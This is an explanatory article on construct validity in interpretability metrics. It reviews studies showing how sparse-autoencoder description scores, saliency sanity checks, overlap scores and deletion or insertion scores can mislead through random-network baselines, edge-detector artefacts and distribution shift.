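# Construct validity failures in interpretability metrics and how they were caught

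## What interpretability metrics are meant to measure, and what validity means

Interpretability is AI research that tries to explain how neural networks arrive at their outputs. An explanation may be a heat map over an image, a written label for a neuron, or a diagram of the parts of a network that carry out some task. Researchers compare explanations using metrics, which score how good each explanation is. But they can't observe that quality directly, a difficulty psychologists have long had in testing personality and intelligence. Psychologists call such a property a construct. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading the score as a measure of that property.

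Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, studied sparse autoencoders, models that rewrite a network's internal activity as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. A language model wrote a description of when each sampled dictionary entry fires, and a standard metric measured how well the description predicted the firing. In many settings, the descriptions scored about as well for networks with random weights, which had learned nothing, as for fully trained ones. Heap and colleagues conclude that a high average score does not prove that sparse autoencoders find something real in trained networks, but they do not conclude that the autoencoders find nothing real.

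### Activations, attribution maps, ablation and AUROC

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. Each layer uses weights learned in training to compute a long list of numbers from the previous list. These intermediate numbers are called activations. A language model computes a separate list of activations at every layer for each token (a word or piece of a word) it processes.

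Some explanations describe activations, while others, such as attribution maps, describe the input. An attribution map scores each part of an input by how much it mattered to the output. When the parts are the pixels of an image, people usually call it a saliency map. As Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) point out in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, the many methods for making these maps produce different results for the same image and output, so an analyst needs some way to choose between them.

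The usual way to test an explanation is ablation, which means removing or replacing part of an input, or part of a network's internal activity, to see what changes. If a saliency map correctly marks twenty pixels as the most important in a picture of a frog, painting over them should sharply reduce the classifier's confidence in "frog", while painting over the twenty lowest-ranked pixels should barely change it. Removing a pixel means replacing it with something else, perhaps the average colour of the dataset or a random one, and Tomsett and colleagues found that this choice alone could change which saliency method scored best.

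Many metrics end in a yes-or-no prediction, such as whether a given token makes a given dictionary entry fire. For these the common summary is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. A small example:

- Two tokens that make the entry fire get scores of 0.9 and 0.6.
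- Two tokens that do not make it fire get 0.7 and 0.2.
- The firing token has the higher score in three of the four possible pairings (0.6 against 0.7 is the exception), so the AUROC is 3/4, or 0.75.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Guessing gives 0.5, a perfect ranking gives 1, and anything below 0.5 means the ranking is reversed. A high AUROC doesn't show why the scores are ordered well, and most problems with interpretability metrics concern that question.

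### Faithfulness and plausibility

Faithfulness is the construct that interpretability researchers most often care about. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines it as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and distinguishes it from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people.

Suppose a classifier sorts film reviews into positive and negative just by counting exclamation marks. An explanation of a positive verdict that highlights the words "superb" and "moving" is plausible but wrong about the classifier. A faithful explanation would highlight the exclamation marks, but most readers would probably assume the explanation tool was broken.

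Mistaking a plausible explanation for a faithful one can do harm. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible outcome in that case, because it encourages unwarranted trust.

Jacovi and Goldberg reject asking people to judge whether an explanation is faithful, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. They also reject comparing explanations with reasons that human annotators have marked as correct, since this rewards an explanation for matching what the model ought to have done.

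Testing whether people make better decisions with an explanation doesn't establish whether the explanation is true. Suppose a tool highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users find the content words more convincing, so they trust the model more when it is right. Their decisions improve, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model decided.

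Jacovi and Goldberg also warn against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. An explanation simplifies, so it loses information and will differ from what the model does on some inputs. A determined critic can therefore nearly always find a counterexample. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest asking instead how faithful a method is, and for which tasks and inputs.

That still leaves the word "reasoning" undefined, and *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) notes that most work continues to define faithfulness informally. It proposes that attribution scores must predict the effects of a stated family of interventions to within a stated tolerance, and that the model must have been trained on the kind of altered states those interventions create. Under this definition, an explanation is faithful only for particular interventions. It might be faithful for erasing single words but not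 whole sentences, so anyone who reports a score has to say which interventions it covers.

### Where construct validity comes from

The idea of construct validity took shape in an American Psychological Association committee that worked from 1950 to 1954 on what researchers should investigate before publishing a test. Two of its members, Cronbach and Meehl, set out the reasoning in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955). Until then, the standard procedure was to correlate a test with an outcome, called a criterion. This works when the tester cares about the outcome itself, as when an employer wants to predict job performance. It doesn't work for a trait like proneness to anxiety, because no single outcome is equivalent to the trait.

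In an invented example from Cronbach and Meehl, test X correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. That correlation is enough to predict sweating, but claiming that X measures anxiety proneness requires ruling out other explanations. For example, X might measure academic ambition, and ambitious students sweat when they fail. If so, threatening their finances should give a different result from threatening their grades. X also correlates 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale and 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness, but hardly at all with social class or vocational aims. These results are consistent with the anxiety interpretation and rule out the ambition one. Cronbach and Meehl call the expected relations around a construct its nomological network, and validating a test means checking its scores against many separate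 relations in that network.

A faithfulness metric also has a network of expected relationships, though few people write it down. For instance, the score should fall when an experimenter scrambles the model's weights, and it should not depend on how tidy the explanation looks. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) also requires checks to be independent, meaning that a check must be able to refute the explanation and must rest on something the explanation could not have shaped.

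*Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) turned the expectations into a procedure. A test should agree with other measures of the same construct (convergent validity) and should not agree too closely with measures of different constructs (discriminant validity). People often forget the second requirement. A classic example of a test that failed it is a 1930s test of "social intelligence". In the data that Campbell and Fiske reprint, three of its subtests correlated with one another at 0.23 to 0.31 and with subtests of ordinary mental alertness at 0.29 to 0.48, so they had at least as much in common with an intelligence test as with one another.

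The procedure calls for measuring several constructs by several methods, because sharing a method can also make scores agree. When schoolchildren rated their peers, the ratings for courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74. The courtesy ratings correlated at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy, so the children's ratings mostly reflected the rating method.

Two interpretability metrics that both work by altering pixels should correlate more strongly because they share a method. Tomsett and colleagues compared two such metrics, both proposed as measures of a saliency map's faithfulness. One altered pixels one at a time, and the other altered them cumulatively, starting with the most important. Across images, the correlation between the two ranged from only 0.00 to 0.34, depending on the saliency method, so at least one of them was mostly measuring something other than faithfulness.

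The standard terms for the ways a score can go wrong come from *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (Messick, 1995). Construct underrepresentation means that the test leaves out part of the construct, and construct-irrelevant variance means that the scores also depend on something outside it. This outside influence can make a test too hard, as when pupils who know the history do badly on a history exam because they read poorly, or too easy, as when a reading test uses a passage that some pupils already know well.

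A single interpretability score can have both faults. A metric that rates a description by how well it predicts when a dictionary entry fires doesn't measure whether the entry affects the model's output. It is also irrelevantly easy for an entry that fires on one particular word, since almost anyone could describe such an entry, whether or not the network had learned anything.

### Reliability

A metric is reliable if it gives the same score when someone measures the same thing again. In the classical theory that Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026) summarise in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, an observed score X is the sum of a true score T and a random error E, and reliability is the share of the variance in X that comes from T:

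ρ = σ²(T) / σ²(X)

The term "true score" is misleading because it means whatever stays stable from one measurement to the next, which may not be the construct.

A hypothetical example shows how a metric can be reliable without being valid. Suppose a metric's scores for a set of explanations have a variance of 100, made up of three uncorrelated parts: 20 from real differences in faithfulness, 70 from how strongly the network reacts to images with holes in them, and 10 from noise. The metric's reliability is (20 + 70)/100 = 0.90, which most people would call excellent, but the share of variance that reflects faithfulness is only 0.20. Averaging over more images will reduce the noise without changing the variance caused by the network's reaction to holes. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) describes perfect agreement among judges who all see the same distorted input as "a high-reliability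 measurement of the wrong thing".

Low reliability puts a ceiling on validity. If noise accounted for 80% of the variation in a metric's scores, faithfulness could account for at most 20%. Reliability is therefore an easy thing to test first, and Tomsett and colleagues did so with a small image classifier, four saliency methods and an edge detector that doesn't use the network. They ranked the methods by their scores on each of 10,000 test images and measured how well the rankings agreed using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for chance agreement. Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable. The best value for any version of the metrics was 0.48, or 0.37 without the edge detector, which was easy to rank. The study covers one classifier on one dataset, and Tomsett and colleagues present it as proof only that such metrics can be unreliable.

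### The missing answer key

Cronbach and Meehl recall that people first trusted thermometers because they roughly agreed with the human sense of hot and cold, and early intelligence tests because they agreed with schoolteachers. Both instruments later surpassed these crude standards. Faithfulness metrics can't start the same way, because people first judge an explanation by how plausible it seems, so a metric that starts by agreeing with human judgement starts by measuring plausibility instead.

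Researchers usually can't check an explanation against the network's true computation, because they rarely know what that computation is. If they did, they would have little need for the explanation. Tomsett and colleagues tried to build test cases with known answers, using images generated by simple rules. They managed this only with very simple models, and the results did not carry over to more complex ones.

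There may not always be one right answer to find. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that for many common questions, several incompatible explanations can fit the data from a network equally well. Redundancy is part of the reason. If two separate pathways can each produce a behaviour alone, removing either one may change nothing, and an ablation score would then rate both as unimportant.

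Networks have an advantage over people as subjects of measurement, because an experimenter can change any number inside a network and run it again, or scramble its weights and see whether the score drops. These checks are easy to run, but metrics have multiplied faster than researchers have checked them. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review, counted more than 400 metrics for explanations in 362 sources and grouped them into 41 distinct kinds. *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics* (2026) reports that researchers rarely validate a metric outside the setting where it was developed. AI benchmarks have a similar gap. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) cites a review of 445 language-model benchmarks in which slightly under half had no reported construct validation.

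### Validity belongs to a reading of the score

No list of valid metrics can exist because, as Cronbach and Meehl put it, "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." Messick likewise locates validity in the meaning of the scores and in the actions people base on them. The history exam with the heavy reading load is a poor measure of historical knowledge, but the same scores might be a good predictor of success in a job that needs both history and reading.

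A description of a dictionary entry might earn an AUROC of 0.85. That score is adequate evidence that the description helps predict when the entry fires, even if the network is random. It is weak evidence that training taught the network the concept in the description until someone shows that random networks score lower. It is even weaker grounds for relying on the entry to warn of deception in a deployed model, because the entry may not fire on deception in conversations unlike those in the test.

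Some measurement theorists object to including use in the definition of validity, because they see what a score means and whether to act on it as separate questions. The objection has some force, since a perfectly accurate score can still be used foolishly. But anyone who wants to oversee an AI system with an interpretability metric needs to answer both questions.

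## Attribution maps judged by whether they look right

The easiest way to judge an attribution map over a photograph is to look at it. If a classifier labels the photograph "dog" and the bright part of the map covers the dog, the map seems to work. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) notes that visual appeal often guided researchers in designing these methods. To quantify this impression, researchers compare the map with a region a person has marked.

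### Overlap with human markings

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*, proposed a score called the pointing game. It uses photographs in which annotators have marked every object. The analyst produces a map for one category, say "dog", and finds its brightest point. A point on a dog, or within 15 pixels of one, is a hit. For each category,

accuracy = hits / (hits + misses)

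and the final score is the average over categories.

Intersection over union (IoU) compares whole regions. If M is the set of pixels that the map highlights most strongly and H is the set that the annotator marked, then

IoU = |M ∩ H| / |M ∪ H|

which is 0 when the regions do not touch and 1 when they coincide. The result depends partly on how bright a pixel must be to count as part of M.

These scores partly measure where photographers place objects. Zhang and colleagues scored 69.5% on a standard set of everyday photographs by always pointing at the centre of the image, without using the network. Layer-wise relevance propagation, a well-known attribution method, scored 68.1% on one of their networks. On a harder subset, with smaller objects and more than one kind of object per image, the centre rule fell to 42.6%, but relevance propagation still scored lower, at 41.3%.

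Even with harder photographs, the pointing game assumes that the network uses the same parts of the image as a person would. One of the failures Zhang and colleagues show is a map for "sink" that highlights the faucet. Sinks and faucets usually appear together, so the network may well have learned to recognise sinks by their faucets. If so, the map is right about the network, but the pointing game marks it wrong. Jacovi and Goldberg's objection to human-annotated reasons applies here too.

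Suppose a classifier recognises cows entirely by the grass they stand on. In a photograph divided into 100 squares, an annotator marks 20 squares as cow. The classifier uses 30 squares of grass, 2 of which the annotator also marked.

- A faithful map highlights the 30 grass squares. The overlap is 2 squares and the union is 48, so the IoU is 0.04. The brightest point is in the grass, which counts as a miss.
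- An edge detector, which finds sharp changes in brightness and never consults the classifier, highlights 25 squares, 18 of them on the cow. The union is 27, so the IoU is 0.67, and the brightest point is a hit.

Suppose a classifier recognises cows by the grass around them. A faithful attribution map would highlight the grass, but an edge detector would outline the cow and so overlap with it better. Anyone who chooses between the two maps by overlap will pick the edge detector, and won't discover the classifier's reliance on grass until it fails to recognise a cow on a beach. A low overlap score would reveal that reliance only if the map were already known to be faithful.

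### Better overlap on tumour scans

The cow example has a medical counterpart. Wallis and Buvat (2022), in *Clever Hans effect found in a widely used brain tumour MRI dataset*, classified tumours with high accuracy without any information about the tumours. They suspect that radiologists unintentionally revealed the tumour class when they chose which slice of each scan to include.

*Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues, 2026) used the same dataset to study explanation regularisation, which trains a network to produce maps with a desired property as well as correct answers. The maps came from Grad-CAM, which computes a weighted sum of a late layer's feature maps. Each feature map records where some pattern appears in the image and is weighted by its influence on the score of the chosen class. Akter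 and colleagues added a term to the training objective that rewards the network when flipping or cropping a scan flips or crops its Grad-CAM map in the same way. Training did not use the tumour outlines that radiologists had drawn.

The dataset has 3,064 slices from 233 patients and covers three types of tumour. Akter and colleagues trained networks with and without the extra term on five splits, keeping each patient's slices together. To measure overlap, they used the pointing game and relevance mass accuracy, which is the share of the map's total brightness that falls inside the tumour. To measure faithfulness, they used three scores that track the classifier's output as highlighted areas disappear or reappear.

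| Measure | Ordinary training | With consistency term |
|---|---|---|
| Classification accuracy | 93.63% | 94.87% |
| Pointing game | 27.24% | 36.02% |
| Relevance mass accuracy | 11.17% | 18.01% |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Region removal (higher is better) | 0.57 | 0.57 |

Both overlap scores rose clearly, while one faithfulness score improved, one got worse and one stayed the same. The 0.05 differences in faithfulness are no larger than the typical variation between splits. The gain in overlap therefore can't be treated as a gain in faithfulness. These results don't prove that faithfulness stayed the same, though, because the three scores have problems of their own.

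The results are most striking for pituitary tumours. Both versions of the network classified more than 94% of them correctly, but the brightest point of the map landed on the tumour less than 13% of the time. Overlap can't show whether those maps are bad explanations or good explanations of a network that relies on something else in the slice. The study covers one dataset, one network design, one attribution method and one random seed, which is enough to warn against equating the two properties but not to estimate how often they differ.

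### Randomising the weights and the labels

Adebayo and colleagues looked for a check that needs no human opinion about where the map should point. They reasoned that a map which explains what a network has learned should change if the network loses what it has learned. Their weight check works as follows:

1. Produce a map for an image using the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the output layer with random numbers and produce the map again.
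3. Randomise the next layer down as well, and continue until the whole network is random.
4. At every stage, measure how similar the new map is to the original.

They also ran a version that randomises only one layer. Their similarity measures included the structural similarity index (SSIM), a standard measure of how alike two images look, and the rank correlation between the two maps' pixel scores.

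In their other check, they shuffled the training labels, so that a picture of a 3 might be labelled 8, and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network can only guess on new images. They then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. If the maps stayed the same, they could not have been explaining the relation between images and labels.

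The simplest method Adebayo and colleagues tested is the gradient map, which scores each pixel by how much a tiny change in it would change the class score. Gradient maps changed both when the network was randomised and when the labels were shuffled, and so did Grad-CAM maps. Guided Backprop also computes a gradient, but it discards negative values as it works back through the network, which gives a cleaner picture. Its maps stayed almost the same however much of the network was randomised. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies Guided Backprop and Grad-CAM maps together, did no better. With shuffled labels, Guided Backprop maps did change visibly, but they still marked most of the digit as evidence for the answer.

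Two other methods gave mixed results. Gradient × input multiplies the gradient by the pixel's value, and integrated gradients does something similar but averages over faded versions of the image. After several blocks of layers had been randomised, the outline of a bird was still recognisable in their maps. But the signs were scrambled, so that pixels that had counted for the answer now counted against it, and the rank correlation fell to about zero almost at once. It stayed high only when Adebayo and colleagues ignored the signs, as many published pictures of such maps do.

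### Why an edge detector looks like an explanation

Adebayo and colleagues found that an ordinary edge detector produces pictures strikingly similar to some saliency maps. They explain the resemblance with a very small network. It slides a 3 × 3 filter across the image, computes a weighted sum of nine pixels at each position, replaces negative results with zero, and adds everything up to give an output y. The gradient for the pixel in row i and column j is

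∂y/∂x(i, j) = Σ a(i+k, j+m) · w(k, m), with k and m running from −1 to 1

where w holds the filter's nine weights, and a is 1 wherever the filter gave a positive result and 0 elsewhere. In a patch of even sky, a has the same pattern around every pixel, so every pixel gets the same score. At the edge of a wing the pattern changes, and so does the score. The outline therefore appears even when the weights are random. Adebayo and colleagues suggest that something similar happens in deep networks, but they don't prove it.

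Multiplying the gradient by the input also adds structure to the attribution map. In a picture of a white digit on black, the background pixels are zero, so their scores are zero whatever the gradient is. The digit therefore shows up in the map even if the gradient is noise.

Viewers find such maps convincing because the maps seem to confirm what they already know. If asked why the picture shows a bird, they would also point to the bird's outline.

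### Whether the result depends on the task

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, accept that a map should depend on the network, but they argue that the experimental results reflected a feature of the images rather than a fault in the methods. A picture of a handwritten digit contains nothing but the digit. A random network still responds to it, so its map may highlight the digit, as the correct map for the trained network does. The two maps then agree even if the method is perfectly sensitive to the weights.

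They therefore built tasks in which a trained network should attend to something that a random one would not single out. In one task, each image joined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the label always came from a particular group of five categories that included espresso. For a network trained on this task, Guided Backprop highlighted only the espresso. For a random network, or one not trained on this task, it highlighted both halves. In another task, each image contained a digit and sometimes an added shape. Guided Backprop highlighted the digit for a network trained to name digits and the shape for a network trained to detect shapes. The plain gradient did equally well, so the check gave no reason to prefer it to Guided Backprop.

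These demonstrations use example maps that the reader compares by eye, so they don't show how reliably Guided Backprop succeeds, but they do refute the general claim that it ignores the network. The original finding still matters to someone debugging a classifier of ordinary photographs. If the maps look the same before and after training, that person can't use them to learn what training did, even if the maps happen to highlight the right object.

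### Noise, and the order of randomising

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, raise problems with the measurement itself. SSIM contains the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_AB is the covariance between matching patches of the two maps, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. Identical patches give 1. Patches of unrelated noise have a covariance near zero, so the factor is near zero too, which the check treats as an excellent result. A "method" that ignored the network and scattered random dots over the image would therefore get close to the best possible score. Gradients in deep networks are noisy, and Binder and colleagues argue that this partly explains why they did so well.

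Randomising from the output layer downwards causes a different problem, because it leaves the lower layers intact for most of the procedure. If those layers don't respond to the smooth surface of a lake, no change higher up can make the output depend on the lake, and a faithful map should leave it dark both before and after randomisation. Strong signals also tend to survive randomisation. Suppose two equally numerous groups of activations feed into a neuron with random weights, and the activations in one group are ten times as large as those in the other. By a theorem of Binder and colleagues, when the strong group's total effect is positive, the weak group outweighs it only about 3% of the time.

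Many modern networks also have skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer of such a network, its class scores stayed strongly correlated with the original ones. The network had barely changed, so a faithful map should barely have changed either, but the check would have penalised such a map.

The result of the check can depend heavily on how the layers are randomised. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) applies the check to a tool that explains how far apart a network places two images. At the fourth layer listed, the correlation between the maps from before and after randomisation was 0.02 when layers were randomised from the top down, but 0.92 when only that layer was randomised. The high correlation might mean that the tool is insensitive to that layer, or that the layer has little effect on the network's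 output.

Binder and colleagues also found that Guided Backprop beat the plain gradient and integrated gradients on a test that blurs the highlighted regions and measures the drop in the classifier's confidence. They concede that blurred images are unnatural, so this is weaker evidence than the mathematical argument. They conclude that the randomisation check can show whether the weights affect a map at all, but should not be used to rank the methods that pass.

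### Attempts to repair the check

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to make it possible to rank methods. One of their revisions averages each map over 50 slightly noisy copies of the image before comparing maps, so that a method gains less from being noisy. Gradient-based methods did worse under this version, as expected from Binder and colleagues' argument. But the SSIM gap between the best and worst methods narrowed only slightly, from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another.

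The other revision drops the comparison of maps and measures how much more complex the map becomes when the whole network is random:

score = (ξ(random) − ξ(trained)) / ξ(trained)

Here ξ is the entropy of the map's binned values, which is high when the values are spread evenly over many bins. This version placed Guided Backprop above the plain gradient, reversing the 2018 result. But entropy ignores where the values are, so a map whose bright area moved from the bird to the sky would score zero if the mix of values stayed the same. In some settings, this version also ranked established methods, including Grad-CAM, below random attributions.

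Hedström and colleagues scored the reliability of each version of the check in sixteen settings, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The original scored between 0.52 and 0.69, and the entropy version between 0.55 and 0.74. The revisions helped, but not enough to settle which method is best. Every method they tested changed at least somewhat when they randomized the network, so all of them, including Guided Backprop, passed by the yes-or-no standard.

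### What a pass or a fail shows

Even the yes-or-no standard requires deciding how much change is enough. Sriram and Conati (2023), in *Evaluating the overall sensitivity of saliency-based explanation methods*, note that the original check set no threshold, and they propose counting a map as changed if its SSIM with the original map is below 0.99. This threshold is lenient, since 0.95 to 0.99 still means "good" similarity to the human eye on the scale they take it from.

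A method that fails the test gives much the same map for this network and these images whether or not the network has learned anything, which is a good reason not to use it for debugging there. The result does not show that the method would fail on images with several competing objects, or that its map highlights the wrong part of the image.

Passing the weight check shows only that something about the map depends on the weights. Even that is uncertain with a noisy method, because its maps differ from run to run anyway. One of the paper's NeurIPS reviewers in 2018 considered the tests useful initial checks, not an ultimate measure of quality. *Unifying VXAI* still lists the weight check among its measures of fidelity, but it also describes a complementary test that changes the network without changing its behaviour. The map should stay the same under this test, so random noise would fail.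 A map could pass both tests and still highlight the wrong pixels, because neither test changes the highlighted pixels to see whether the output depends on them.

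## Deletion, insertion and stability scores that track distribution shift and robustness

Deletion and insertion scores quantify the effect of ablation by measuring how quickly a classifier's confidence falls as the parts of the input that an attribution map highlights are removed, or recovers as they are restored.

### How the scores work

To compute a deletion score:

1. Use the map to rank the image's pixels or patches from most to least important.
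2. Record the classifier's confidence in its original answer.
3. Replace the top-ranked patch with a filler, such as black or grey, and record the confidence again.
4. Continue down the ranking until the whole image is gone.
5. Plot the confidence against the fraction removed, and measure the area under the curve.

A small area under the deletion curve is good because the model's confidence fell early. Insertion starts from an empty or blurred image and restores the patches in the same order, so a large area is good.

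Tomsett and colleagues studied a close relative, which averages the drop in confidence f over L removals and then over all the images:

AOPC = (1 / (L + 1)) · Σ [f(x₀) − f(xₖ)], with k running from 1 to L

Here x₀ is the original image and xₖ is the image after k removals. The average should be large when the tester removes the most relevant pixels first and small when the tester removes the least relevant first.

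The text versions use the probability p that the model gives to its original answer:

comprehensiveness = p(full text) − p(text without the highlighted words)

sufficiency = p(full text) − p(highlighted words alone)

Suppose a model rates a film review as positive with probability 0.95. The probability falls to 0.40 when "superb" and "moving" are deleted, and to 0.90 when only those two words are kept. The first drop, 0.55, is the comprehensiveness score (higher is better), and the second, 0.05, is the sufficiency score (lower is better). *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) averages each score over highlights that cover 5, 10, 20 and 50% of the text.

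All these scores depend on the assumption that confidence falls because the model has lost evidence. But removing evidence also leaves a hole in the picture or a gap in the sentence, and the model may react to that.

### A worked example with four patches

A classifier that tells dogs from cats might be 0.90 confident that a photograph shows a dog. Suppose the photograph divides into four patches: the dog's head, its body, grass and sky. Only the head and body carry evidence, so seamlessly replacing the dog with more scenery would lower the confidence to 0.50, which is chance level.

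The tester greys out patches instead. The grey blends into the dog's grey coat, but a sharp grey square in a blue sky is unlike anything in the training photographs, and it happens to raise this classifier's score for "cat".

| Patch | Drop from lost evidence | Drop from unnatural picture | Total drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Body | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Grass | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
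| Sky | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

This example assumes that the drops in confidence add up. A faithful map ranks the patches head, body, grass, sky. As the tester greys them out in that order, the confidence falls from 0.90 to 0.60, 0.50, 0.40 and 0, which gives an area under the curve of 0.49. A wrong map ranks them sky, grass, head, body. The confidence then falls from 0.90 to 0.50, 0.40, 0.10 and 0, which gives an area of 0.36, so the wrong map gets the better (lower) deletion score.

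With seamless replacement, the faithful map would have an area of 0.58 and the wrong map 0.78, so the faithful map would score better. The wrong map scored better earlier only because of distribution shift, as the classifier had never trained on pictures with grey squares.

### Why the reaction to a gap is not an explanation

Hase and colleagues accept that replacing part of the input with a grey square lowered the trained model's confidence, which one could take to mean that the score is right about this classifier. They object that people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from its data, and the model's reaction to the replaced region may reflect something else.

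One example uses BERT, a widely used language model, trained to label single words as positive or negative. To measure a word's importance, the tester replaces it with a special mask token. Every altered input is therefore the same lone mask token, which never appeared in the training data. The model's output for that token depends largely on the model's design and training settings, yet it is used to calculate every importance score.

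To measure the problem, Hase and colleagues removed the same random tokens in five ways and compared the models' accuracy. Since the missing tokens were the same, any difference had to come from the method of removal. In one comparison, replacing tokens with zeros lowered accuracy by 10.45 percentage points more than replacing them with the mask token.

They then trained new models on both complete texts and copies with 50 to 95% of the tokens removed. This lowered accuracy on ordinary text by an average of 0.7 points but raised it by up to 22.9 points on text with tokens removed. The explanation scores changed a great deal, with the comprehensiveness of explanations found by random search falling from 55.78 to 31.62 points on a dataset of yes-or-no questions.

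The ranking of explanation methods also changed. LIME explains a prediction by fitting a simple linear model to the network's outputs on many altered copies of the input, and Anchors looks for a set of words whose presence nearly always keeps the prediction the same. On one dataset of sentence pairs, Anchors had better sufficiency than LIME for ordinary models (11.93 against 20.00, where lower is better), but LIME did better for models trained on depleted text (27.08 against 30.96). Some of this change could be real, because the new training may have altered how the models reason. But a ranking that depends on whether the model was trained on text with gaps is a poor guide to which method is more faithful in general.

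### Masked photographs

Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, found a similar problem in image classifiers. They blacked out image patches for a ResNet-50, which slides filters across the image and so needs something in every position. They could leave patches out entirely for a vision transformer, which processes an image as a set of separate patches.

When Jain and colleagues removed patches from images, the ResNet's predictions soon changed, even when the least relevant patches were removed first. Many of the new predictions were "maze", "crossword puzzle" or "carton", which suggests that the network was responding to the pattern of black squares. With a quarter of the image removed, its predictions were mostly unrelated to the original ones. The transformer's predictions usually stayed the same even when large parts of the image were missing.

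A deletion test would score explanations of the ResNet too highly, because the ResNet's confidence falls whatever the map highlights. Comparing its scores with the transformer's therefore partly measures how well each network tolerates masking. Jain and colleagues showed this by removing the top patches from four rankings: LIME's explanation of the network itself, its explanation of a copy trained from a different random start, its explanation of the other network, and a random ranking. For the ResNet, all four changed the answer at about the same rate. For the transformer, its own explanation changed the answer most often, followed by the copy's, and the other two had little effect.

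Jain and colleagues used a different removal method for each network, so their experiment does not show that transformers are immune. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (Cohen, Chefer and Wolf, 2025) shows examples in which altering random pixels also changes a vision transformer's prediction, although most of the picture is still visible.

In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) separate the two factors by varying the method of removal within a single transformer. They trained the transformer to classify breast MRI scans as no lesion, benign or malignant, and computed deletion scores for several kinds of map. One method replaced patches with a black far darker than anything in the test scans. Another, attention masking, stops the transformer from using the patches.

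| Deletion area (lower is better) | Black | White | Darkest value in scan | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |

With black filler, the best map beat a random ranking by only 0.009, and HiResCAM, a variant of Grad-CAM, did slightly worse than random. With attention masking, the best maps beat random by 0.176. The order of the top two also changes with the filler, but the differences between them are well within the margin of error. The study is therefore much better evidence that black filler hides the difference between real and random maps than that the filler changes which good method ranks higher. It tested one network, which classified only 57% of its 116 test scans correctly.

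### Scores that disagree about the same maps

Tomsett and colleagues found that the ranking of methods depends on the order in which pixels are removed, as well as on the filler that replaces them. When they removed the most relevant pixels first, gradient × input or SHAP (a method based on dividing credit among features) scored best, depending on the filler. When they removed the least relevant pixels first, an edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition scored best, and gradient × input came last.

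The edge detector has an advantage here because it ranks large areas of uniform colour as unimportant, and painting over them with the dataset's average colour destroys little information. Painting the same colour along an edge only changes the contrast, so the edge stays visible.

Tomsett and colleagues used Krippendorff's alpha to measure agreement from image to image. Agreement was best when they removed the most relevant pixels first, but it was still poor. Alpha was only 0.28 when they removed the least relevant pixels first, and 0.18 for a score that alters one pixel at a time and correlates the drops in the model's output with the saliency map's values.

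The correlations suggest that the scores may have tracked how easily each image was disrupted, whatever the map. A faithful map should produce a large drop in confidence when the most relevant pixels are removed first and a small drop when the least relevant are removed first. Yet images with a large drop in one order tended to have a large drop in the other, with correlations from 0.11 for the edge detector to 0.77 for SHAP. Different methods' scores also rose and fell together across images, with average correlations of 0.47 to 0.67 when the most relevant pixels were removed first. Tomsett and colleagues didn't test whether ease of disruption explained these patterns, and some images may also be easier to explain well.

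### More natural ways to remove things

Leaving patches out, or masking attention, is the simplest repair, but it only works for networks that can process an incomplete input. For other networks, training on masked inputs helps. When Jain and colleagues retrained their ResNet on images with half the patches missing, its answers became much steadier under masking. The drawback is that the retrained network is a different network. An auditor who has to explain a classifier already in use can't retrain it and assume that the explanation carries over. (A related repair deletes the highlighted pixels from the training images and trains a new network on what is left, which tests an explanation method as a whole but can't score a single map.)

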